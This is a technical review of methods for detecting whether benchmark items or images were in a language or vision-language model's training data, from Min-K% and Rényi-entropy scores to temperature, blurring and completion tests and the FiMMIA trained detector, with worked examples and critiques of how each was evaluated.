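WikiMIA contains 394 old Wikipedia articles about events (members) and 394 about events from 2023 onwards (non-members). On this benchmark, Min-K% reached an average AUC of 72% across five models, compared with 67% for perplexity. Detection improved with longer texts and larger models, but was harder when the training set was larger, the example appeared less often, or the learning rate was lower.

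Min-K% still treats a given token probability as the same evidence of training, whatever the probabilities of the other tokens. Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.2 in two contexts. In the first, eight other tokens have 0.1 each, while in the second, one other token has 0.8. Min-K% gives the target log 0.2 = −1.61 in both contexts, although the target is the model's most likely token only in the first.

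Min-K%++, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), corrects for this by scoring each token as

(log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ is the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, with each token weighted by its own probability, and σₜ is the standard deviation. The final score is again the average of the lowest k%. In the first context, μ is −2.16 and σ is 0.28, so the target scores +2.0. In the second, μ is −0.50 and σ is 0.55, and it scores −2.0.

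Zhang and colleagues derive the idea from an argument about continuous data. Maximizing the likelihood of training examples tends to flatten the slope of the likelihood at those examples and make its curvature negative. Training examples therefore tend to sit on or near local peaks, where any small change makes them less likely. They checked this on an image generator and found that altering single pixels of training images lowered the likelihood. Words can't change by small amounts, so for text they compare the actual token with the other tokens that could have appeared there. This step is an analogy, so the support for it comes from the experimental results.

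| Score | What it corrects | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on MIMIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| Min-K% | Easy tokens hiding the outliers | 67.8% | 55.9% |
| Min-K%++ | The same probability meaning different things in different contexts | 78.3% | 58.7% |

The WikiMIA figures are averages over five models on the shortest passages, and the MIMIR figures are for the largest model tested, which has 12 billion parameters. For one of the WikiMIA models, subtracting μ alone raised the AUC from 68.0% to 77.3%, dividing by σ alone raised it to 75.0%, and doing both raised it to 84.8%.

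MIMIR takes its members and non-members from the training and test splits of the same text collection, so they differ much less than WikiMIA's old and new articles do. Min-K%++ beats perplexity by about 12 points on WikiMIA but only about 4 on MIMIR. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) likewise reports AUCs mostly between 50% and 60% for both Min-K scores, except on computer code from GitHub. *Gap-K%* (2026) proposes a score based on the gap between the target token and the model's most likely token.

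On a multiple-choice answer such as "B", which is a single token, Min-K% is the same test as perplexity.

### How to score a picture without target tokens

All three scores require target tokens, which a picture lacks. Li and colleagues worked around this with a four-step procedure that also scores the text surrounding the picture.

1. The tester gives the model the picture and a fixed instruction, such as "Describe this image in detail", and the model writes a description.
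2. The tester feeds the picture, the instruction and the finished description back to the model as one input.
3. The model outputs a probability distribution for the next token at every position. The tester cuts this series into three slices, for the image, the instruction and the description.
4. The tester computes a score from one slice, or from the instruction and description together, and compares it with a threshold.

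The text slices can carry evidence about the picture because the picture comes first and the model processes its input from left to right, so every prediction about the text depends on the picture. The instruction is the same each time, so if the distributions over it differ between two pictures, the pictures must be the cause. But the distributions may differ because one picture shows a cluttered street and the other a plate of fruit, even if the model remembers neither.

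Scores that need a target work on the two text slices, but on the image slice the tester can only use scores that need no target. In the description, however, the targets are words that the model itself chose. If it always picks the most likely token, Min-K% only measures how confident the model was in the least certain parts of its own description.

### MaxRényi-K% and ModRényi

Li and colleagues' main score needs no target. It rests on the assumption that a model is more confident about what comes next when it has trained on the picture or text before. They measure confidence with the Rényi entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread out. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … and a chosen order α,

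H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σⱼ pⱼ^α

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its limit there is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. As α goes to infinity, the formula approaches −log of the highest probability. A larger α gives more weight to the most likely tokens.

MaxRényi-K% follows the same reasoning as Min-K% and averages the entropy over the K% of positions where it is highest. At K = 0 the score is the single highest entropy, and at K = 100 it is the average over all positions. A low score suggests that the model was trained on the item.

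Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a slice of two positions. At the first position the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At the second they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With α = 2, the formula reduces to −log Σ pⱼ². The squares at the first position add up to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, which gives an entropy of 0.65. At the second they add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which gives 1.20. MaxRényi-0% is therefore 1.20 and MaxRényi-100% is 0.93. The same calculation for other orders gives:

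| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First position | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Second position | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| MaxRényi-0% | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| MaxRényi-100% | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Entropy can't distinguish a model that is confidently right from one that is confidently wrong. For text with known targets, Li and colleagues therefore propose a variant, ModRényi, which falls as the target's probability p_y rises and increases with the probability of every other token. With a = |α − 1|, its value at one position is

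(1/a) [(1 − p_y)(1 − p_y^a) + Σ pⱼ(1 − (1 − pⱼ)^a)], with the sum over all tokens j except the target

and the score of a text is the average over its positions. At α = 2 this simplifies to (1 − p_y)² + Σ pⱼ², which is the Brier score long used to grade weather forecasts. If the target at the first position above is the token with probability 0.7, the value is 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. If the target is one of the tokens with 0.1, it is 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.02 = 1.32. The Rényi entropy is 0.65 in both cases.

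MaxRényi-K% and Min-K%++ can disagree about whether an item was in the training data, because they rest on different assumptions about how training changes a model's predictions. In the earlier example of a target with probability 0.2, Min-K%++ indicates membership more strongly in the context with nine plausible tokens, because the target is more probable than any other token. An entropy score indicates membership more strongly in the other context, because its Shannon entropy is lower (0.50 compared with 2.16).

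### The detection rates of 2024

Li and colleagues tested image detection on data they called VL-MIA. In its Flickr part, the members were 300 photographs from COCO, which the tested models had trained on, and the non-members were 300 photographs uploaded to Flickr from January 2024. These are the AUCs for LLaVA-1.5:

| Score | Image | Instruction | Description | Instruction and description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
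| Perplexity | | 37.8% | 66.7% | 55.9% |
| Min-K%, k = 20 | | 37.4% | 67.0% | 37.0% |
| ModRényi, α = 1 | | 35.9% | 65.9% | 50.2% |
| MaxRényi-100%, α = 0.5 | 70.2% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| MaxRényi-10%, α = 1 | 62.3% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 74.3% |

On another model, MiniGPT-4, the best AUC was 79.5%. This was weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024 that token probabilities reveal which pictures a model has trained on, because most of the effect disappeared when later studies took members and non-members from matched sources. For the same kinds of score, *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found AUCs of 41% to 53%, and *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found none above 60%.

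The 2024 results were weaker than the best AUCs suggest. The setting that reached an AUC of 74.3% on LLaVA identified only 12% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Li and colleagues also tried a dozen versions of MaxRényi-K% on up to four slices, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. When they enlarged the Flickr set to 2,000 pictures, the best AUC fell from 74.3% to 65.8% on LLaVA and from 79.5% to 68.5% on MiniGPT-4.

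The instruction slice is particularly unreliable. Perplexity has an AUC of 37.8% there, so members usually had higher perplexity than non-members. Li and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with a picture tends to start describing it right after the word "Describe", which makes the rest of the instruction less likely, but they leave this idea for later research. Changing the instruction to "Please introduce this painting" lowered MaxRényi-100% at α = 0.5 from 72.6% to 60.9% on the instruction slice, but only from 71.3% to 70.0% on the description.

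For text, whether scores with or without a target worked better seemed to depend on how much the model had changed since it trained on the example. On 64-word answers from LLaVA's instruction tuning, its last stage of training, ModRényi, which uses a target, reached 99.3%, while the best score without a target reached 83.5%. On 128-word Wikipedia passages from the much earlier pretraining of its language model, the best entropy score, which uses no target, reached 68.8%, while perplexity, which uses one, reached 55.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that later training disturbs the probabilities of exact words more than the model's general confidence. Results from a third model, LLaMA-Adapter, fit this explanation, because its language model had changed little since pretraining and the two kinds of score did about equally well. The explanation is plausible, but the seen and unseen texts also differed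 in style for the instruction-tuning answers (LLaVA's versus GPT-4's) and in date for the Wikipedia passages.

### When the picture makes the words easy

A model given the picture assigns high probabilities to words that match it, whether or not it has trained on the item. Suppose two benchmark items ask for the speed limit on a road, and the answer to both is "B". The first item is a non-member with a large, sharp sign, and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The second is a member with a blurred sign, and training has raised the probability of "B" from 0.4 to 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A test that treats lower loss as evidence of training would pick the non-member. Zhu and colleagues list this variation among the main reasons membership inference is hard on multimodal models, because the features of a single picture move the token probabilities so much that they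 dilute any trace of training.

Leaving the picture out removes this help, but it may also remove the cue that would have triggered the memory. In *Lost in Modality*, Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026) measured the picture's effect by scoring each question and its answer options with the picture and again with it masked. They applied six text-based scores to four open models, DeepSeek-VL, DeepSeek-VL2, InternVL-1.5 and InternVL-2.5. The scores were the loss, the loss corrected by a reference model, the loss corrected by zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++, and ReCall, which compares a text's likelihood with and without known non-members placed before it.

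The members came from the training split of ScienceQA. With ScienceQA's test split as non-members, all 48 AUCs fell between 47% and 53%. Adding the picture never changed an AUC by more than 3 points.

The picture made a large difference with non-members from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Tong and colleagues chose AI2D because they found no report that the four models had trained on it.

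| Model | Loss, text only | Loss, with picture | Min-K%, text only | Min-K%, with picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-VL | 66.6% | 65.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.3% | 53.8% | 47.5% | 31.3% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 68.0% | 61.8% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 67.4% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 38.3% |

Adding the picture lowered the AUC in 21 of 24 comparisons across all six scores. The main exception was the loss corrected by a reference model, whose AUC rose by 9 points on DeepSeek-VL and by 24 on DeepSeek-VL2.

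The lowest AUCs don't fit well with Tong and colleagues' conclusion that pictures mask the signal of membership. Masking would move the AUC towards 50%, but the AUC for Min-K% on InternVL-1.5 fell from 50.1% to 28.6%. An AUC of 28.6% separates members from non-members as well as one of 71.4%, but in the opposite direction, because the non-members looked more familiar than the members when the picture was present.

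A simpler explanation is that AI2D's diagrams often contain printed labels that reappear in the answer options. A model that can read "larva" in the diagram will give the word a higher probability in the options, which would raise the lowest token probabilities and therefore Min-K%. Tong and colleagues did not test this, but the same scores did not separate ScienceQA's training items from its test items, so the AI2D results probably reflect differences between the two datasets more than memory of ScienceQA. They also raise the possibility that ScienceQA's test split had leaked into pretraining, in which case its training and test items did not differ in membership.

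A tester cannot reuse a threshold calibrated on text alone once pictures are present. For DeepSeek-VL, a high Min-K% score indicated membership when the pictures were left out and non-membership when they were included.

### How many probabilities a tester needs

A tester can compute any of these scores for an open model. A closed model may return only some of the probabilities, which limits some scores more than others.

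| Score | What the tester needs at each position |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity, Min-K% | The target's probability |
| MaxRényi-K%, α = ∞ | The highest probability |
| ModRényi | The target's probability and, for a close approximation, the few highest |
| MaxRényi-K%, α = 2 | For a close approximation, the few highest probabilities |
| MaxRényi-K%, α = 1 or less | The full distribution |
| Min-K%++ | The full distribution |

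Suppose an interface returns only the five highest probabilities, 0.80, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining 0.05 is spread over tens of thousands of tokens in an unknown way. This barely affects the Rényi entropy at α = 2, because the five squares add up to 0.6465 and, since no hidden token can exceed 0.02, the hidden squares add at most 0.001. At α = 0.5, however, the entropy is 7.5 if the remainder is spread evenly over 31,995 tokens and only 2.7 if it is spread over 100. The spread also affects Min-K%++, whose σ is 3.0 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

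Li and colleagues tried their test on GPT-4, whose interface at the time returned only the top five token probabilities. They assumed a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens. The best AUC was 81.5%, at α = 0.5, on data whose non-members were pictures generated by DALL-E. On the Flickr photographs it was 63.0%. Under the even-spread assumption, the score at α = 0.5 depends mostly on how much probability fell outside the top five. That is a reasonable measure of confidence, but not the Rényi entropy of GPT-4's actual distribution. OpenAI has also not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could confirm which pictures were members.

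An interface of this kind returns probabilities only for the words that the model generates. The tester therefore cannot get probabilities for the image and instruction slices, or the loss on a reference answer that the model did not give. Multiple-choice items are a partial exception, since the letters A to D will often all be among the top five tokens at the position where the model answers. Some closed systems return no probabilities, which rules out every score in the table and leaves the tester with only the model's replies. *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025) assumes that this is true of closed systems generally.

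## What can be inferred when only the model's replies are visible?

A tester who sees only a model's replies can still choose the picture, the instruction and often the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The tests in this section use that control to look for signs of training. Other factors also affect the results of each test, such as how easy or typical the picture is. A high detection rate is therefore convincing only if the members and non-members used to measure it were alike except that the model was trained on the members.

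### Repeated descriptions of one picture

If a model was trained on a picture together with a description, it may keep describing that picture in the same words. For an unfamiliar picture, several wordings may be about equally probable, so the descriptions should vary more. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li et al., 2025) bases a test on this idea.

1. The tester asks the model to describe the picture ten times at a temperature of 0.5.
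2. The tester measures the similarity of every pair of descriptions. Ten descriptions give 45 pairs.
3. The average similarity is the picture's score, and a high score points to membership. A tester with several pictures from one source averages their scores, because a set shows a tendency that is too weak to see in a single item.

Two measures of similarity are common. Cosine similarity compares the vectors that an embedding model produces for two texts, and it is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. It mostly captures meaning. Rouge-2 counts the two-word sequences that the texts share, so it captures wording.

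The temperature has to be moderate. At very low temperatures, the model repeats itself about every picture, and at very high ones, it no longer keeps even familiar wording consistent. Hu and colleagues found that ten descriptions worked noticeably better than five, but that more than ten added little.

The test is weak on single pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues tried it in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (2026), using the COCO and Flickr photographs in VL-MIA, a dataset by Li and colleagues (a different team). On LLaVA-1.5, the AUC was 58.7%, and at a false-positive rate of 5% the test identified 4.7% of members, which is no better than chance. On LLaMA-Adapter, with 2,000 pictures, the AUC was 38.6%, so the descriptions of members varied more than those of non-members.

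A picture can score high because it is simple, even if the model never trained on it. Any competent model asked ten times to describe a red apple on a white table will give much the same description each time. Hu and colleagues largely rule this out for their own results, because they trained the models themselves and randomly split one collection of instruction-tuning data into members and non-members, so neither group should contain more simple pictures than the other. The two groups in VL-MIA come from different sources and years, so one could contain more simple pictures. The problem also remains for anyone who applies the test to a new benchmark. If the benchmark consists of plain diagrams, its scores will be high whether or not the model has seen it. A later section covers how the test performs on controlled data.

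### Replies at different temperatures

Hu and colleagues' main idea concerns the temperature itself. At each position a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

If the best token's score is 4 points above the runner-up's, the best token is 55 times as probable as the runner-up at temperature 1 but only 7 times as probable at temperature 2. If the lead is half a point, the ratio falls only from 1.6 to 1.3.

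Training on an answer raises the scores of its tokens above those of other tokens. The model's reply to a training item should therefore be close to the reference answer at a low temperature and much further from it at a high one. The reply to an unseen item should change less, because it is less close to the reference answer to begin with. In Hu and colleagues' illustration, a higher temperature cuts the probability of the correct token from 0.93 to 0.17 for a member, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for a non-member. The result for leaked MATH problems described earlier, where a higher temperature removed most of the gain, is consistent with this explanation.

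Training on a single item has only a small effect on the model's reply to it. Hu and colleagues trained a LLaVA model, asked it 1,000 member questions and 1,000 non-member questions, and measured how close its replies came to the reference answers. This measure separated members from non-members with an AUC of 56.7%. They therefore test whole sets of items, using four methods that depend on what the tester has. A tester who has only pictures must rely on having the model describe them repeatedly. The other three methods also require the questions and reference answers.

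| Variant | What else the tester needs | Replies per item | Result on LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow model | Similar data, and the means to train a model on it | Up to 16 | Accuracy above 80% with 5 items and 90% with 10 |
| Reference set | Items known to be non-members (or members) | 1 | AUC of 93% with 20 items |
| Target only | Nothing | 2 | AUC of 79% with 20 items and 94% with 100 |

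These results are for questions that call for reasoning, and the AUCs are for whichever measure of similarity worked best.

In the first variant, the tester trains a stand-in for the target, called a shadow model, and so knows which items it was trained on. The tester queries the shadow model at up to 16 temperatures, records the mean and variance of the similarity to the reference answers at each one, and trains a small classifier to tell member sets from non-member sets. The tester then applies the classifier to the target's replies. The paper's main result, an AUC above 80% for sets of only five LLaVA samples, appears to come from this variant, which requires the most from the tester. The variant is less accurate when the tester has less data. For sets of 40 items on MiniGPT-4, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 80.9% when the shadow model had a quarter as much training data as the target.

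The reference-set variant queries the model once per question, at a single low temperature, and checks whether the replies are closer to the reference answers than they are for known non-members.

The target-only variant asks each question at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.6. For a set of g items, it computes

z = (s_low − s_high) / √((σ²_low + σ²_high)/g)

where s is the average similarity to the reference answers at each temperature and σ is its standard deviation. Take 20 items with a standard deviation of 0.15 at both temperatures. If the average similarity falls from 0.85 to 0.70, z is 3.2, and if it falls to 0.75, z is 2.1. Both values are statistically significant, but all they establish is that temperature changes the replies, which is true of any data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and report AUCs instead of using the usual cut-off. But computing an AUC requires sets whose membership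 is already known. A tester with a single suspect benchmark gets a number such as 3.2 and has no way to tell whether it is high.

Longer replies made detection harder, whereas with token probabilities, 64 words gave a much clearer result than 32. This is probably because when the model writes freely, one early departure from the reference answer changes everything after it. A tester measuring probabilities instead scores the model on each word of the reference answer, so every word adds evidence.

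An easy question can produce the same sensitivity to temperature as a memorized one, because the model answers both correctly and with high confidence. A familiar style can have the same effect. ChatGPT wrote LLaVA's tuning answers, and a model tuned on such text will produce replies close to other answers in that style. Hu and colleagues' experiments again rule out both explanations by splitting a single dataset, but they don't show what happens when the reference set differs from the target set. For a published benchmark, it is hard to find questions of the same style and difficulty that were certainly not in the model's training data.

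The experiments also suited the method in other ways. The leaked items were in the last stage of training, and detection was easier on LLaVA, whose language model changes during that stage, than on MiniGPT-4, which trains only its connector. The success rate fell when a set mixed members and non-members, and it stayed above 80% only while less than a fifth of the items differed in status from the rest. On multiple-choice items the reply may be a single letter, so similarity to the reference answer measures only whether the reply is correct. A provider can also defeat the variants that need several temperatures by fixing the temperature.

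### Blurred pictures

People can often recognize a familiar photograph even when it is out of focus. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, look for a similar effect in models. They corrupt a picture, for instance by blurring it, and measure how much the model's response changes. A small change suggests that the picture was in the training data.

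One version of the test requires access to the model's internals. The tester passes the original and the blurred picture through the encoder and connector, which produce one vector for each patch of the picture, and averages the cosine similarity over the patches. On VL-MIA's 300 COCO and 300 Flickr photographs, this gave an AUC of 88.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the version for closed models, the tester queries the model twice, asking for a concise description of each picture, and compares the two descriptions with an embedding model. Here the AUC was 65.2%, and the test identified 13.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The pictures had to be blurred much more heavily when comparing replies than when comparing vectors, presumably because a slight change in the vectors rarely changes the words.

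A further check by Wu and colleagues suggests that their best result may not come from LLaVA's own training. When they took the vectors directly from LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP, before the connector, the AUC was 88.5%, slightly higher than their earlier result. LLaVA's developers had kept that encoder frozen, so LLaVA's training can't have changed it. Wu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's own earlier training may have included the photographs. That would count as exposure, but only to pictures and perhaps captions, which wouldn't give the model the answers to benchmark questions.

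The other possibility is that the COCO photographs withstand blurring better whether or not the model has seen them, since a picture with large, plain shapes loses less than one full of fine detail. The data don't rule this out, and another of Wu and colleagues' findings suggests that such differences matter. Pictures generated by DALL-E 2, which the model had not seen, often withstood damage better than the photographs they were modelled on, whether or not those photographs were members. The test failed on data that used these generated pictures as non-members.

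The version based on replies has the same problem. If blurring barely changes the encoder's output, the language model receives nearly the same input twice and tends to write nearly the same description, even if it was never trained on the picture.

*DistractMIA* (2026) makes a more targeted change, inserting a distracting element into the picture and comparing repeated replies. The tester chooses the distractor using a small reference set from a public source such as COCO. This choice could bias the test if it favours distractors that separate COCO-like pictures from others. *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* tries to correct for what the model would know without having seen the picture. This is the right correction because general knowledge is the main rival explanation for every test in this section.

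### How well a description fits its picture

Li, Lu and colleagues' own test needs only one reply per picture. They expect a model to describe a picture from its training data more accurately and in finer detail than a new one. The procedure is short:

1. The tester asks the model to describe the picture as accurately and specifically as possible.
2. A separate encoder, such as CLIP, converts the picture and the description into vectors in a shared space, where matching pictures and texts lie close together.
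3. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is the score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of membership.

The test's AUC for LLaVA-1.5 was 82.1% on the 600 VL-MIA photographs, and it identified 33.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The AUC fell to 76.0% on the largest version of the data. For two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the AUC was about 74% on 200 photographs.

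The threshold that Li, Lu and colleagues recommend makes the test much less useful than these figures suggest. They average the scores of about 60 known non-members and use the result as the threshold. Roughly half of all non-members score above that average, so the test wrongly flags them. In the reported results, it catches 90.3% of members but also flags 50.6% of non-members. At those rates, if 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items had leaked, the test would flag about 90 leaked items and 455 clean ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss most of the leaked items.

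A model may also describe a photograph accurately because its subject is common, rather than because the photograph was in its training data. The paper illustrates its idea with a member photograph of a bus, which LLaVA describes accurately, and a non-member photograph of a toy tractor, which LLaVA mistakes for a real one. But a toy tractor is harder to describe than a bus, whether or not a model has seen the photograph. COCO consists largely of photographs of common objects, while the Flickr non-members are whatever people uploaded from January 2024, so comparing the two sets can't distinguish familiarity with a photograph from familiarity with its subject.

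Li, Lu and colleagues show that the result holds under several changes. With three other encoders, the AUC on LLaVA-1.5 was 80.7% to 81.6%, and it stayed above 70% under heavy noise and blur. It fell below 70% only when they cropped the picture to a tenth of its content, which usually removed the main subject. This is good evidence that the test measures something stable, but a difference in subject matter would also persist under these changes.

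Hu and colleagues' data offer a better check, because their members and non-members come from the same source. They adapted an older test for captioning models that also relies on the similarity between picture and text, and found it "entirely ineffective" on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. They attribute this to modern models describing pictures well whether or not the pictures were in their training data. The two tests aren't identical, but Hu and colleagues averaged over sets of items, which should have made any real effect easier to detect. The 82.1% is therefore probably due more to how the photographs were chosen than to LLaVA having memorized them.

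The closed models' knowledge cut-off dates make it very unlikely that they trained on the 2024 photographs, but the paper can't confirm that they trained on the COCO ones. The earlier test on GPT-4 had the same problem.

### Completing a question from the benchmark

A completion test checks for recall directly by giving the model the beginning of a benchmark question and asking for the rest. If the model reproduces a long, unusual continuation nearly word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text. The base models that reproduced HumanEval and other benchmarks provided this kind of evidence.

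Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, ran such a test on their own multimodal benchmark of 3,466 questions from Korean examinations. They gave three models the first 35% of each question with its image and asked for the rest. They used only questions longer than 150 tokens, because shorter ones often open with a generic instruction that is little help in predicting the rest. In a second round, they added the examination's name and year in case this helped the models recall the question. Each round takes one query per question. A fourth model then rated each continuation's faithfulness to the original from 0 to 100 and recorded refusals and invented content.

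GPT-5-mini refused at least 94% of the time. So did Gemini 3 Pro, except on the technical qualifications with the hint, where it refused 79% of the time. Only Gemini 3 Flash attempted most of the continuations.

| Source of the questions | Faithfulness, no hint | Faithfulness, with hint | Refusals, no hint | Refusals, with hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil service examinations | 14.2 | 13.1 | 17.5% | 24.7% |
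| National Competency Standards | 10.1 | 6.5 | 29.1% | 50.2% |
| Technical qualifications | 15.7 | 18.6 | 19.7% | 15.6% |
| Academic Olympiads | 10.5 | 10.9 | 23.1% | 37.6% |

Lee and colleagues report no strong evidence that memorized questions explain the benchmark scores. They add that the models may still have been exposed to the questions, since the training data are not public. That caution is justified. The test had little chance of finding a leak in two of the three models, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have continued.

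KMMMU's filtering also made recall less likely to show up. KMMMU started with about 68,000 questions and removed every one that any of four models answered correctly, including two earlier Gemini models. This would have removed any question whose answer those models had memorized, so the remaining questions may provide little evidence about leakage in the original examinations.

Lee and colleagues collected the technical qualification questions by crawling the web, whereas the other sources were mostly digitized documents, so these questions are the most likely to have reached a training set. Gemini 3 Flash's continuations were also most faithful on these questions, and the hint helped most there. The differences are small, and standard phrasing in technical exams could account for them, but this is the pattern one would expect from slight exposure.

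A model can complete a question well without having seen it, mainly because the wording is predictable. Many exam questions follow a formula, and a model that knows the formula can guess the ending. The image can also help, since more than two thirds of KMMMU's images contain text, some of which may reappear in the missing part of the question. Lee and colleagues can't rule out such guessing because they had no comparable set of newly written questions to show how closely a pure guess would match the original. The lack of a comparison hardly matters for scores as low as theirs, but a tester who found a score of 50 would need one before attributing the score to recall.

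## How does a trained detector estimate the probability that an item was seen?

Most of the tests so far give an item a score and leave the tester to decide how high a score is suspicious. A trained detector learns that decision from examples. The tester takes models whose training data are known, records how they respond to items they have and have not seen, and trains a classifier on the records. The classifier then outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each item.

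The idea comes from Shokri and colleagues' early work on membership inference. They proposed training the classifier on shadow models, which Hu and colleagues also used (*Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models*, 2024). *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026), short for Framework for Multimodal Membership Inference Attacks, presents a detector of this kind for items with images, audio or video.

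### Comparing an item with altered copies

To separate the effect of training on the loss from the text's difficulty, *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) compares a text x with slightly altered copies of it, called neighbours. A language model trained to fill in blanks replaces some of the words, and the score is the original's loss minus the average loss of the n copies:

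L(x) − (1/n) Σₖ L(x′ₖ)

If a text is difficult, its copies should be about as difficult, so difficulty largely cancels out. A strongly negative score suggests that the model has learned this particular wording.

But some changes matter more than others. Replacing "big" with "large" hardly affects a sentence, while replacing it with "purple" should raise the loss of any competent model. Semantic membership inference, which Mozaffari and Marathe proposed for text in 2024, accounts for this. According to Wu and Cao, it measures the change in meaning as a difference between two embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and gives this to a neural network along with the change in the model's predictions. Training the network requires some known members.

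### FiMMIA's procedure

Emelyanov and colleagues used MERA Multi, a Russian-language benchmark. Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025) built it from 11 image, 4 audio and 3 video datasets and described it in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*. The benchmark's licence forbids training models on the data, so a detector would be useful to its developers, who include Emelyanov and Fenogenova.

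1. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on the items, using LoRA. Call the original model M and the fine-tuned copy M_leak.
2. Each item has a text t, which joins the question and the answer, and a picture or recording s. The tester makes 24 altered copies of the text, six by each of four methods: masking random words and having a Russian language model fill the gaps, deleting words, duplicating words, and swapping words. The picture or recording stays the same.
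3. Both models compute their loss on the original text and on every copy. For copy k, the loss difference is ΔLₖ = L(t, s) − L(t′ₖ, s). It is usually negative, because most changes make a text less natural.
4. A separate model E turns each text into an embedding, and the tester computes Δeₖ = E(t) − E(t′ₖ).
5. The tester normalises the loss differences with their mean μ and standard deviation σ: zₖ = (ΔLₖ − μ)/σ.
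6. A classifier f receives zₖ and Δeₖ and learns to output 0 if the losses came from M and 1 if they came from M_leak.

To examine a suspect model, the tester repeats steps 2 to 5 with it and averages the classifier's output over the 24 copies:

A(t, s) = (1/24) Σₖ f(zₖ, Δeₖ)

The pretrained classifiers in ai-forever's *FiMMIA* collection are small, with about 10.1 million parameters each. Given the layer sizes in the paper, more than nine tenths of these parameters process the embedding difference, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers, while the loss difference is a single number.

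### One item, with invented numbers

The documentation for ai-forever's *FiMMIA* code repository gives an example item with a recording and a question in Russian: "How many times is a strong splash of water heard?" The options are 10, 4, 12 and 8, and the answer is B.

This example uses invented losses and outputs, and four altered copies instead of the 24. Suppose the original model's loss on the unaltered item is 2.10, the fine-tuned copy's is 0.60, and both models have μ = −0.45 and σ = 0.25.

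| Altered question | Model | Loss | ΔL | z | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking: "How many times is a loud splash of water heard?" | Original | 2.20 | −0.10 | +1.4 | 0.15 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | −0.50 | −0.2 | 0.85 |
| Deletion: "How many is a strong splash water heard?" | Original | 2.45 | −0.35 | +0.4 | 0.30 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.30 | −0.70 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| Duplication: "How many many times is a strong splash of water water heard?" | Original | 2.30 | −0.20 | +1.0 | 0.20 |
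| | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | −0.40 | +0.2 | 0.65 |
| Swapping: "How water times is a strong splash of many heard?" | Original | 2.60 | −0.50 | −0.2 | 0.35 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.60 | −1.00 | −2.2 | 0.90 |

The average output is 0.25 for the original model and 0.80 for the fine-tuned copy.

### What the embeddings contribute

Two rows of the table have the same z, −0.2, but their outputs are 0.85 and 0.35. The detector can distinguish them because it uses the embeddings, which reflect how much each edit changes the meaning. Replacing "strong" with "loud" barely changes it, so a rise of 0.50 in the loss suggests that the model had seen the exact wording. Swapping "water" and "many" garbles the question, so the same rise is unsurprising even if the model had never seen the original.

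The embedding differences can only help the classifier interpret the loss. Each one appears twice in the training data, once with label 0 and once with label 1, so a classifier that used only the embedding differences would be right half the time. Kudriashov found that both losses and embeddings strongly influence trained detectors, which is consistent with the classifier using them in combination.

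This is better than using embeddings when members and non-members are different texts. In that case, a network can learn to separate old news from recent news, for example, without using the target model's losses. Emelyanov and colleagues warn that embedding models are particularly good at picking up such differences. But FiMMIA's protection depends on the pairing. If someone uses a trained detector to compare two different benchmarks, the embeddings will differ between them, and the detector may score one kind of text higher because of that difference.

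### What the labels compare

The pairing also removes distribution shift from the experiment. The same questions and pictures appear under both labels, so the detector cannot use differences in year, style or subject to predict the label. Several of the tests described earlier did not control for this.

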